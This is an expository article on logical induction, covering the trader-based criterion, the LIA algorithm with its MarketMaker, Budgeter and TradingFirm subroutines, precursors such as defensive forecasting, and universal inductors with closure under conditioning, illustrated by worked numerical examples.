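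Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. It wins at every price. The market would clear at a price where the trader neither buys nor sells, but no such price exists because its order jumps from +1 to −1 at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the number of shares in a strategy to be a continuous function of the prices, so a trader's order can't jump. For example, a trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and adjust its order steadily in between. It would buy half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents, so 50 cents clears the market. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another has a market-clearing price, because its order must be zero at some price in between.

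A continuous trader in effect reads prices with limited precision, because a small enough change in price barely affects its order. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a market needs some restriction of this kind to have accurate beliefs about its own prices. They mention that one could instead hide the prices from traders and show them only random truth values, with each sentence's probability of being true equal to its price.

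### The criterion and the Dutch book test

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that sets each day's prices in response to the traders' strategies.

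The classical Dutch book test is much harder to pass. In the notation of *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a set of bets S costs S·c at an agent's credences c and pays S·w in world w. The agent fails if there is any S for which

S·w < S·c in every world w.

A single set of bets is enough, however small the loss and however long the bookie took to find it. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, permits a price of 10 cents on a digit of π that the bookie has already computed, because the bookie wins at most 90 cents per share, and only until the deductive process settles the digit and the price adjusts. A market fails the criterion only if some polynomial-time strategy can keep finding such errors forever.

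The criterion also answers the objection that Ian Hacking's proposal penalised only conflicts with facts the reasoner already knows. A trader can buy a sentence long before the deductive process proves it, then profit when it does. If an efficient program can identify an endless supply of underpriced theorems, the market has to raise their prices or lose without limit.

The criterion is stricter than the classical test in one respect, however. A Dutch book has to win in every world, whereas a trader can exploit the market with unlimited gains in only some plausible worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them. The deductive process may never confirm that any of the worlds with unlimited gains is the right one.

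The criterion allows any finite loss, so it constrains only the infinite sequence of prices and cannot rule out the prices on any particular day. A market could satisfy it and still have absurd prices for the first million days.

### Why polynomial time

Some limit on the traders is unavoidable. For each day n of any computable market, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can run the market's own program to find this price, which tells it whether χ_n is true. It then orders one share if χ_n is true and sells one if χ_n is false. The order is a constant, so the continuity rule doesn't exclude it, and the trader gains at least 50 cents. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading another, it never risks more than a dollar, and it exploits the market.

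This is Putnam's diagonal argument with a trader in place of the sequence that defeats a predictor. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) contains a similar result about markets that forecast a trader's next order from past orders. A market that receives the trader's position before setting the next price avoids this problem, since it can move the price against that position. A logical inductor relies on a similar advantage because it can compute the traders' strategies before it sets prices, but it can't do this for a trader that must first compute those same prices.

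Any class of traders that the market has time to simulate would avoid the difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is convenient in proofs. Feeding the output of one polynomial-time program into another gives a program that still runs in polynomial time, whereas two programs that each take time n² can take time n⁴ when combined. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues write that the choice "is not crucial to the definition".

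With a stricter class, such as traders that run in linear time, the market could be faster to compute, but it would miss patterns that only slower traders can find. A looser class has the opposite effect. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example that starts with an ordinary logical inductor P, where f(n) is the time needed to compute P's price for χ_n on day n. A second inductor P′ also resists every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). In the first market, the price of χ_n on day n tends to 50 cents, because no polynomial-time trader can tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. Traders in the second market have time to calculate the answer, so the price there tends to $1 when χ_n is true and to zero when it is false.

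Both markets satisfy the criterion, but their average does not. When χ_n is true, the average price is close to 75 cents, and when χ_n is false it is close to 25 cents. A trader can therefore buy when the price is near 75 cents, sell when it is near 25 cents, and make about 25 cents each time. Averaging two coherent probability distributions always gives another coherent distribution, so coherence alone is not enough to satisfy the criterion.

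### Why prices converge

To prove that logical inductors have a property, one usually supposes that a market lacks it and then describes an efficient trader that would exploit the failure. For example, this method can be used to prove that the price P_n(φ) of every sentence φ approaches a limit P∞(φ) as n grows.

Suppose the price of φ never converges. Then there are fractions p and ε > 0 such that the price falls below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it keeps dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60 cents. A trader can try to profit by buying low and selling high. It doesn't need to predict the swings, because it only has to react to the current price.

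This plan needs two corrections before it counts as exploitation. First, a rule that buys when the price drops below 40 cents is discontinuous, so the trader has to increase its orders gradually as the price falls. Second, the trader has to limit how much it has at risk. If it bought on every cheap day, it could accumulate 10 shares before one price rise, 100 before the next, and 1,000 before the one after that. It would profit from each batch, but the amount at risk would grow without limit.

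The corrected trader never holds more than one share. Let H be the fraction of a share it holds at the start of the day.

1. If the price is below 45 cents, it buys part of the missing 1 − H. The part grows steadily as the price falls, and at 40 cents or less the trader buys all of it.
2. If the price is above 55 cents, it sells part of H. The part grows steadily as the price rises, and at 60 cents or more the trader sells everything.
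3. Between 45 and 55 cents, it does nothing.

In general, buying starts at p − ε/2 and selling starts at p + ε/2. The trader therefore pays at least ε/2 less than p for everything it buys and receives at least ε/2 more than p for everything it sells. Let V be the total number of shares it has traded so far, counting purchases and sales alike. Then

cash ≥ −p·H + (ε/2)·V ≥ −p + (ε/2)·V,

where H now stands for its current holding. The holding is worth zero or more in every world, so the trader's net worth is at least as large as its cash. It can never be down by more than p dollars. Each time the price swings from one extreme to the other and back, the trader sells a full share and buys a full share, which adds 2 to V and at least ε to the bound. In the example, that is at least 10 cents per cycle. There are infinitely many cycles, so the trader's net worth grows without limit in every world.

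The trader is also efficient, because its strategy for day n consists of about n copies of the same short formula, one for each day so far, and a program can write that out in polynomial time. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. Nobody has to know p and ε in advance, because the criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, including one with the right values of p and ε written into its program.

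*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that no market with fixed prices satisfies the criterion, even one that offers the limiting prices P∞ from the first day. Take an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the theory leaves open, and consider the 2^m possible sets of answers to the first m of them. Exactly one set is correct, so the prices of the 2^m corresponding sentences must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the difference. At least one of these sentences therefore costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. A trader can go through all such sentences for every m, spending $1 on a new one each day and selling it the next day at the same price. It never risks more than that dollar. But when it buys a sentence priced at 2^(−m) dollars or less, it holds at least 2^m shares, which would be worth at least 2^m dollars if the sentence were true. In a logical inductor the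 prices keep moving, so a trader can't rely on getting its dollar back.

According to the post, this suggests that the criterion may be too strong, because the huge gain exists only on paper, for a day at a time, in a world that may have no finite description. The post proposes two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's worth to grow towards infinity and stay high, whereas the present definition accepts occasional peaks. A reply to the post sketches a trader that would defeat constant prices even under the second definition. It spends 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, each time on a longer combination of sentences, priced low enough that the money buys at least one whole share. It never spends more than $1 in total, and if all the sentences are true, its worth rises without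 limit and doesn't fall back.

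## The algorithm that computes unexploitable prices

To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program they call LIA, which takes a deductive process as input. Each day it outputs rational prices for a finite list of sentences, and all other sentences have a price of zero. The subroutine TradingFirm merges the efficient traders into one large trader, using another subroutine, Budgeter, to limit how much each can lose. A third subroutine, MarketMaker, then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

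### Clearing the price of one sentence

Suppose two traders want to trade a single sentence φ. At a price of p dollars, trader A orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader B orders 0.3 − p shares. The market counts A's orders with a weight of ½ and B's with a weight of ¼, so the combined order is

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p.

This is zero at p = 0.70. At that price, A offers to buy 0.2 shares and B offers to sell 0.4, and weighting reduces each order to 0.1 shares. The market sells to A what it buys from B, so it breaks even whether or not φ is true. If φ is true, A gains 3 cents and B loses 3 cents. The price is closer to A's 90 cents than to B's 30 cents because A has twice the weight.

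Some orders never reach zero. For example, a trader might want at least one share at any price. The market can then charge $1, since nobody profits from paying $1 for something worth at most $1. Similarly, if a trader always sells, the market can set the price to zero.

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, proves that this rule always works for one event at a time. In their game, a gambler called Skeptic announces a continuous function that gives its bet at each possible probability. Forecaster then announces a probability at which the bet is zero. If there is none, the function has the same sign everywhere, and Forecaster announces 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever happens. To find the zero, Forecaster repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, discarding the lower half if the bet at the midpoint is positive and the upper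 half otherwise. Ten halvings leave an interval less than a thousandth wide.

### MarketMaker: clearing many prices at once

Halving an interval is not enough for several sentences, because the order for one can depend on the price of another. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ, and consider a trader that orders q − p shares of φ and 1 − p − q shares of ψ. Changing q to clear the orders for ψ also changes the orders for φ. Here we can set both orders to zero and solve the two equations, which gives a price of 50 cents for each sentence. For arbitrary strategies, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The theorem holds in any finite number of dimensions, and a list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube.

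The function they use adds the trader's order for each sentence to the sentence's price:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

Here V is a list of prices and T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the strategy T orders at those prices. The maximum and minimum keep the result between 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars has no economic meaning, but the algorithm uses only the function's fixed point. In the example with A and B, the function sends p to 0.525 + 0.25p, so the fixed point is 0.70. The function is continuous, as Brouwer's theorem requires, because trading strategies are continuous.

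At a fixed point, the trader leaves φ alone, buys it at $1, or sells it for nothing. If it bought φ at any lower price, the function would raise the price, and if it sold φ at any higher price, the function would lower it. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. Then

(W(φ) − V(φ)) · T(V)[φ] ≤ 0

for every sentence and every world. Adding these up over all the sentences, we find that the day's trades gain nothing in any world. This includes worlds that break the rules of logic, because MarketMaker makes no use of the deductive process.

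Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for computing it, and the prices there may be irrational. For example, a trader that orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading only at p = 1/√2. MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the strategy can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. It tries lists of rational prices for the sentences in the strategy, one by one, until it finds one that passes. To test a list, it computes the strategy's gain for each of the 2^k ways to assign true or false to the k sentences, then checks whether the largest gain is at most 2^(−n) dollars.

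The search always ends because the largest gain is a continuous function of the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. All prices close enough to the fixed point therefore pass the test, and some of them are rational. For the trader that orders 1 − 2p² shares, suppose MarketMaker tries fractions in order of their denominators. On day 3 the allowance is 12.5 cents, and the search stops at 2/3, where the trader can gain at most 3.7 cents. On day 10 the allowance is about a tenth of a cent, and the search continues to 29/41.

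The allowances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than $1. If MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain stays below $1 in every world, so it can't exploit the market.

### Budgeter: limiting each trader's losses

To be useful as forecasts, prices have to withstand many different traders at once, because prices that withstand only one can be useless. Vovk and colleagues give the example of a gambler who bets only that the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Forecaster can defeat this gambler using only the forecasts 0 and 1, announcing 1 whenever the events so far have happened more often than it forecast and 0 whenever they have happened less often. The average difference between outcome and forecast shrinks towards zero, although the individual forecasts are not sensible predictions of the events.

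Simply adding up the traders' orders and giving the total to MarketMaker fails if some traders can lose without limit. Suppose one trader gains $1 every day and another loses $1 every day. Their total gain is always zero, so MarketMaker has nothing to correct, and the market keeps losing to the first trader. Giving the second trader a small weight doesn't help if its losses double every day.

Budgeter deals with this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day it takes the trader's strategies up to that day and the prices of all earlier days. If the trader's net worth has ever been −b or less in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels its orders from then on. Otherwise it multiplies the day's orders by

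the smallest value of 1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + N(W))) over all plausible worlds W.

Here N(W) is the trader's net worth in W from earlier days, so b + N(W) is the money it has left in that world. L(W) is the amount it would lose there on today's orders. If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the orders stay the same. If it would lose $10 in a world where it has $4 left, Budgeter scales all its orders down to at most 40 percent of their original size.

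There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but the trader's orders so far involve only finitely many sentences, so Budgeter needs to check only finitely many combinations of true and false. The possible loss L(W) depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker hasn't set yet, so Budgeter outputs a formula with the prices as variables. The formula uses only operations allowed in strategies, including division by numbers that are at least 1. MarketMaker can therefore treat it like any other continuous strategy.

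Suppose A and B each have a budget of $1 and trade a new sentence every day for several days, using the same rules and weights as before. The deductive process proves each sentence before the next day begins. The table shows orders before weighting and is calculated without MarketMaker's small allowance.

| Day | Price | Shares A buys | Shares B sells | What B has left after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
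| 1 | 70 cents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 88 cents |
| 8 | 70 cents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 cents |
| 9 | 80 cents | 0.1 | 0.2 | nothing |
| 10 | 90 cents | 0 | 0 | nothing |

B loses 12 cents a day for eight days. On day 9 it tries to sell half a share at 80 cents, which could cost it 10 cents, but it has only 4 cents left. Budgeter cuts the order to 0.2 shares, and A's smaller order at the higher price balances it. After that day B can't trade, and the price moves to 90 cents, where A stops buying. Neither trader has changed its strategy. The price has improved only because B ran out of money, and it can't rise above 90 cents until a trader joins that will pay more.

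Budgeter ensures that a trader's net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world. The deductive process never withdraws a sentence, so a world that is plausible today was plausible on every earlier day, and Budgeter has tracked the trader's money in that world from the start. If the trader would never have fallen to −b anyway, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged. This matters for the existence proof because a trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so with a large enough budget it places its original orders and still exploits the market.

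LIA uses the deductive process only to determine which worlds are plausible. A share of φ and a share of "not φ" are together worth $1 in every plausible world, so a trader can buy both whenever their combined price is below $1 and count the difference as a sure gain. According to the post *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the logical induction paper used explicit exchange rules instead. If φ cost 50 cents and "not φ" cost 45, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents in total and exchange them with the market maker for 20 cents. Similar rules covered "and" and "or".

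### TradingFirm: one trader in place of infinitely many

The next step is to include every efficient trader. No program can reliably determine whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm can't pick out the traders that do. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, TradingFirm runs the program on input n for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise the trader places no orders that day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

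It is also impossible to know in advance how large a budget a trader needs. One trader might lose $5 before it begins to make money, and a budget of $3 would shut it down too soon. TradingFirm therefore includes each trader with every budget. Its order on day n is

the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's order with a budget of b dollars).

Trader 1 has weight ¼ with a budget of $1 and ⅛ with a budget of $2. Its weights over all budgets add up to ½, and trader 2's add up to ¼, which are the weights of A and B in the example above. In the full algorithm, B would lose only half its influence when its $1 budget ran out. The versions of B with larger budgets would keep trading and run out of money one at a time.

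The sum has infinitely many terms, but TradingFirm can compute it exactly. Trader k joins only on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. TradingFirm can calculate a limit on what each of them could have lost so far, because the prices in their formulas lie between 0 and 1. Any budget above that limit leaves the trader's orders unchanged. If a trader can't have lost more than $6, for example, its orders are the same for budgets of $7, $8 and so on. The weights for those budgets, 2^(−7), 2^(−8) and so on, add up to 1/64, so TradingFirm can replace all these terms with one.

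### The daily loop and the existence proof

On day n, LIA does the following.

1. It runs the deductive process to obtain D_n.
2. It runs the programs of the first n traders to obtain their strategies.
3. TradingFirm applies the budgets, using D_n and all earlier prices, and adds everything up into a single strategy.
4. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this strategy can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars.
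5. LIA outputs these prices and saves them for the next day.

Garrabrant and colleagues write this as

LIA_n = MarketMaker_n(TradingFirm_n(LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}), LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}).

Every step finishes in a finite time, so LIA is a computable market. To prove that no efficient trader exploits it, suppose that trader k on the list does. This trader joins on day k and misses the first k − 1 days, but that changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market. For some large enough b, it also exploits the market with a budget of b dollars. TradingFirm gives this budgeted version weight 2^(−k−b).

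All the other traders together can cost TradingFirm at most $2. A trader with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b, and the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. So in every plausible world,

TradingFirm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's net worth with budget b) − 2.

If an efficient trader k exploited LIA, its possible gains would have no upper limit, and neither would TradingFirm's. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that TradingFirm's total gain stays below $1, so no efficient trader exploits LIA.

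The same inequality limits how much any one trader can gain. TradingFirm's net worth is always below $1, so trader k with budget b has less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. This bound grows in proportion to 1/weight, whereas the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures grows only with the logarithm of 1/weight. Traders far down the list can therefore win very large sums before the market has to correct the errors they exploit.

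Early prices can be very poor. If the first program on the list doesn't output a valid strategy on day 1, TradingFirm places no orders, and LIA prices every sentence at zero, including "1+1=2". Once the deductive process proves a sentence, its price rises because TradingFirm eventually includes traders that buy proved sentences whenever they are cheap. The program has no step that sets the price of a proved sentence to $1.

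The definition of LIA also leaves open the order in which it lists traders and fractions. Different orders give different prices, so LIA is a family of algorithms, just as Solomonoff induction has a version for every universal machine.

LIA also has no built-in knowledge of what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the deductive process could supply only statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", where each number stands for a basic sentence of arithmetic. The traders have to find any pattern among the numbers on their own.

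### Precursors in learning theory

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending earlier work on prediction markets. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market in which every participant assigns a probability to each event and bets by the Kelly rule. Kelly bettors stake the fraction of their wealth that gives the fastest expected growth over many bets. A bettor who believes an event has probability 0.9, and can buy a contract for 70 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, stakes two thirds of their wealth.

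In this market, the clearing price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Suppose one bettor has two thirds of the money and assigns the event a probability of 0.9, and another has one third and assigns it 0.3. The price is again 70 cents. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by their probability and divided by the price, so their shares of the money become 6/7 and 1/7. If they assign the same probabilities to the next event, its price is about 81 cents.

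A market of Kelly bettors is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture, because each bettor's wealth changes exactly as the weight of a hypothesis does under Bayes' rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues derived the same regret bound for the market as for the mixture. They also simulated 100 bettors, each with a random probability that never changed, betting on an event with a true probability of ½. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency, purely because money moved from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones.

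Unlike LIA's traders, Kelly bettors need a probability for every event and learn the outcome of each bet before placing the next. In LIA, many bets stay open for a long time and some never pay out, so Budgeter has to track each trader's balance in every plausible world.

Readers of the logical induction paper have pointed to defensive forecasting as another precursor. This method, developed by Vovk and colleagues, is essentially MarketMaker for a single event, and it handles self-defeating forecasts in the same way. Vovk and colleagues discuss a sequence devised by the statistician Philip Dawid, which works like Putnam's and makes the event happen exactly when its forecast is below ½. The defensive forecasts come so close to ½ that a bet that varies continuously with the forecast is nearly the same on either side, just as a logical inductor's price for "my price is below 50 cents" approaches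 50 cents.

Vovk and colleagues also tested a defensive forecaster built from bets against poor calibration, meaning forecasts that don't match how often the events happen. They gave it 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros. During the ones, the forecasts rose again but paused for a while near ½. On the random bits alone, its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a one from how often ones have occurred so far.

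Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to Leonid Levin, who also gave Solomonoff induction its rigorous form. In 1976 Levin considered tests of randomness, which give a high score to outcomes that count as evidence against a proposed probability distribution. The average score under the proposed distribution must be at most 1, so high scores are rare if the distribution is correct. Levin proved that for every such test there is a distribution under which no outcome scores above 1. His ideal forecasts are not computable, but Vovk explains that the forecasts in later versions based on betting games are computable if the betting strategy is.

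Later work extended the method beyond single events. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* covers forecasts with many components. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Forecaster announces a probability distribution, as a universal inductor does each day. In both settings, Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from growing. LIA adds Budgeter and TradingFirm, which extend this protection from one known gambler to every efficient trader, including those whose bets the deductive process may never settle.

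## Universal inductors: logical induction over infinite bit strings

LIA's prices on a given day do not form a probability distribution. Only finitely many sentences have a price above zero, and "φ and ψ" may have a higher price than φ alone. LIA also works for one theory at a time, because Budgeter relies on that theory's list of theorems. A universal inductor's beliefs, by contrast, form a complete probability distribution over infinite bit strings on every day, and the same universal inductor can reason about arithmetic, set theory or any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

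### The definition

A universal inductor is an infinite sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that meets two conditions.

1. For every day n and every finite string σ, a program can compute P_n(σ), the probability on day n that the infinite string begins with σ.
2. Let b_i be the sentence "the ith bit is a 1". Each P_n gives a probability to every sentence built from b₁, b₂, b₃, … with "and", "or" and "not". Read as prices, these probabilities form a logical inductor over the empty deductive process.

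The second condition implies the first, since a market is computable by definition. The price of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that make it true. For example, the price of "b₁ or b₂" is P_n(01) + P_n(10) + P_n(11).

The term "universal inductor" is easy to confuse with "universal induction", Rathmanner and Hutter's name for Solomonoff's method. Unlike Solomonoff induction, a universal inductor receives no data unless someone conditions it on some.

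The empty deductive process never lists a sentence, so every infinite bit string remains a plausible world forever, and no bet on a bit ever pays out. Traders also can't profit from mismatched prices on the same day, because all the day's prices come from one probability distribution. The average gain from any trade under that distribution is zero, so a trade that gains on some strings must lose on others.

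Traders can exploit fixed prices here, as they can with any logical inductor. Suppose a market every day prices the bits as tosses of a fair coin. On each day n, a trader buys one share of "the first n bits are all 1s" for 2^(−n) dollars, spending less than $1 in total. If every bit is a 1, each share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth after n days is more than n − 1 dollars. The string 1111… is always plausible, so the trader exploits the market. To avoid this, a universal inductor has to give 1111… a positive probability in the limit. The same reasoning applies to every other computable sequence, and in fact the limit P∞ dominates the universal semimeasure M.

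### Constructing the distributions

The idea of universal inductors dates from shortly after the logical induction paper. The first account stated their main properties without proof. A later construction keeps LIA's traders, Budgeter, and TradingFirm, and changes only the search for prices.

TradingFirm's strategy for day n is a finite formula, so it involves only finitely many bits. Let f(n) be the position of the last of these bits, whether a trader bets on it or only uses its price. The day's prices are then given by a list of probabilities for the 2^f(n) strings of length f(n), with every later bit treated as a fair coin toss. For example, if f(n) is 2, P_n(11010) is one eighth of P_n(11).

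The possible price lists form a simplex. For one bit there are two strings, so the simplex is a line segment. For two bits there are four strings, so it is a tetrahedron, and each corner represents certainty about one string. For f(n) bits it has 2^f(n) − 1 dimensions. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to a simplex as it does to a cube.

We can rewrite every order as orders for individual strings. With two bits, a share of b₁ is the same as one share each of 10 and 11, the strings that begin with 1. Buying one share of every string has no effect, because it costs $1 and pays $1. Buying one share of 00 is therefore the same as paying $1 and selling one share each of 01, 10 and 11.

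Let x be a list of prices and t(x) the list of TradingFirm's orders at those prices. The construction uses the function

new prices = the point of the simplex nearest to x + t(x).

Adding the orders to the prices usually gives a point outside the simplex, where some numbers are negative or the total isn't 1. The second step moves it to the nearest point in the simplex. Both steps are continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

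TradingFirm gains nothing at a fixed point, for a geometric reason. Suppose x is the point of the simplex nearest to x + t. Then the arrow t can't lean towards any other point y of the simplex, since a small step from x towards y would otherwise bring us closer to x + t. In symbols, t · (y − x) ≤ 0. Now let y be the corner that represents certainty about the string σ. The inequality becomes

t(σ) − (the sum of x(ρ)·t(ρ) over all strings ρ) ≤ 0.

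The first term is the value of TradingFirm's shares if σ is the true string, and the sum is what they cost. The difference is TradingFirm's gain, which is never positive, whichever string is true.

If every string has a positive price, no net trade takes place. If some prices are zero, the fixed point lies on the boundary of the simplex, and some trade may remain. TradingFirm's average gain, weighted by the prices, is zero, and none of the gains is positive, so the gain is zero for every string with a positive price. TradingFirm therefore orders the same number of shares, c, of each of those strings, and at most c shares of any string priced at zero. Subtracting c shares of every string changes nothing and leaves only sales of strings priced at zero. The seller receives nothing for these shares and owes a dollar per share if the string sold is the true one.

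As in LIA, the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which TradingFirm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on any string. The rest of the existence proof is also the same.

### An example with two bits

Suppose trader A orders 0.8 − p shares of b₁ at a price of p dollars, and trader B orders 0.5·(0.9 − p) shares. Together they order 1.25 − 1.5p shares, which is zero at p = 5/6. At that price, A sells a thirtieth of a share to B.

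A third trader, C, bets that the two bits should have the same price. If b₂ costs q dollars, C buys p − q shares of b₂ and sells the same number of shares of b₁. The combined orders are

- for b₁: 1.25 − 1.5p − (p − q)
- for b₂: p − q

Both are zero only when p and q are 5/6.

For example, suppose 00, 01, 10 and 11 are each priced at ¼. Both bits then cost 50 cents, and the traders order half a share of b₁ and none of b₂. Half a share of b₁ is equivalent to half a share each of 10 and 11, so the first step gives ¼, ¼, ¾ and ¾. The nearest point of the simplex is 0, 0, ½ and ½. This differs from the starting prices, so they are not a fixed point.

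The condition p = q = 5/6 does not determine all four prices. If r is the price of 11, then 10 and 01 each cost 5/6 − r, and 00 costs r − 2/3. Any r from 2/3 to 5/6 gives a fixed point. Here are three of them.

| | Lowest r | Independent bits | Highest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 11 | 2/3 | 25/36 | 5/6 |
| Price of 10 | 1/6 | 5/36 | 0 |
| Price of 01 | 1/6 | 5/36 | 0 |
| Price of 00 | 0 | 1/36 | 1/6 |
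| Probability that bit 2 is a 1 if bit 1 is a 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 0 |

All three distributions satisfy A, B and C equally well, but their conditional probabilities in the last row range from 0 to 1. The program's choice among them depends only on the order in which it tries fractions. A universal inductor's conditional probabilities are therefore arbitrary until traders start to bet on combinations of bits. Suppose a fourth trader, D, orders 0.75 − r shares of "b₁ and b₂". The only fixed point now has r = ¾, and each of the other three strings costs 1/12.

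Suppose that D leaves and trader E joins A, B and C. E buys one share of b₁ every day at any price. With p equal to q, the orders for b₁ would balance only at $1.50, which is above the maximum price of $1, so the fixed point is the corner where 11 has probability 1. At a price of $1, A and B sell a quarter of a share between them, leaving a net order to buy 0.75 shares of b₁. Subtracting 0.75 shares of every string turns this order into a sale of 0.75 shares each of 00 and 01 at $0. The order breaks even if the first bit is 1 and loses 75 cents if it is 0.

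E cannot keep the price at $1 forever. Strings that begin with a 0 remain plausible, and E loses a dollar a day on them. A version of E with a budget of $5 runs out of money after five days, and Budgeter then cancels its orders. More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. This property, which they call non-dogmatism, applies to every bit in a universal inductor.

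### One inductor for many theories

To use a universal inductor for arithmetic, we assign a bit to each sentence of arithmetic that isn't built from others with "and", "or" or "not". These basic sentences include equations such as "1+1=2" and sentences that begin "there is a number x such that". If "1+1=2" has bit 1 and "1+1=3" has bit 2, then "1+1=2 and 1+1≠3" becomes "b₁ and not b₂". Any efficiently computable assignment works.

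Let ψ_n be the conjunction of all the sentences that a theorem prover has listed by day n, that is, the single sentence that joins them with "and". The inductor's probability for a sentence φ of arithmetic is then the conditional probability

P_n(φ given ψ_n) = P_n(φ and ψ_n) / P_n(ψ_n).

We discard every bit string that conflicts with a proved sentence and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the example, D's orders produced prices that give b₁ probability 10/12. If the prover lists "b₁ or b₂", we discard the string 00, and the probability of b₁ rises to 10/11.

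Conditioning the distributions P_n on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. To reason about set theory, we can condition the same distributions on the theorems of ZFC, the standard axiom system for sets, which gives a logical inductor over ZFC. The unconditioned distributions are not specific to either theory, and even the bit for "1+1=2" has a limiting probability below 1. Any information about arithmetic is in the inductor's conditional probabilities.

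The prover's list for day n must be efficiently computable. The set of all theorems with a proof of at most n characters may fail this requirement, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n. A slower prover that has checked only the first n candidate proofs by day n meets the requirement and eventually lists the same theorems.

The reasoner has a complete probability distribution every day, but it is not logically omniscient. The distribution respects "and", "or" and "not", so on day n it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the prover's list by these rules alone. The list is finite, so a program can check which sentences those are. But arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and in this setting even the rules for "for every" are axioms that the prover must list one at a time. Until the prover has listed everything that a proof of a theorem needs, strings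 in which the theorem is false can still have positive probability.

### Why conditioning preserves the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result closure under conditioning. Conditioning a logical inductor's day n prices on the first n sentences of an efficiently computable sequence gives a logical inductor over the original deductive process with the sequence's sentences added. A universal inductor's original process is empty, so conditioning the inductor on the prover's list gives a logical inductor over that list.

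The proof assumes that an efficient trader S exploits the conditional prices, and uses it to build an efficient trader T that exploits the universal inductor itself. Whenever S buys a share of φ at the conditional price r, T buys one share of "φ and ψ_n" and sells r shares of ψ_n. The total cost is

P_n(φ and ψ_n) − r·P_n(ψ_n) = 0,

because r is the ratio of the two prices. What T's trade is worth depends on the true string.

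| Case | Value of T's trade |
|---|---|
| ψ_n and φ are both true | 1 − r |
| ψ_n is true and φ is false | −r |
| ψ_n is false | 0 |

The first two rows show what S gains or loses by buying φ for r dollars. The third shows that the bet is off if ψ_n is false. In the example, T would buy one share of "b₁ and (b₁ or b₂)" for 10/12 of a dollar and sell 10/11 of a share of "b₁ or b₂" for the same amount. It would gain 1/11 of a dollar if the first bit is a 1, lose 10/11 if the string begins with 01, and break even if it begins with 00.

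On any string that agrees with everything the prover has listed so far, T has the same net worth as S. S's gains on such strings are unlimited, so T's possible gains are too.

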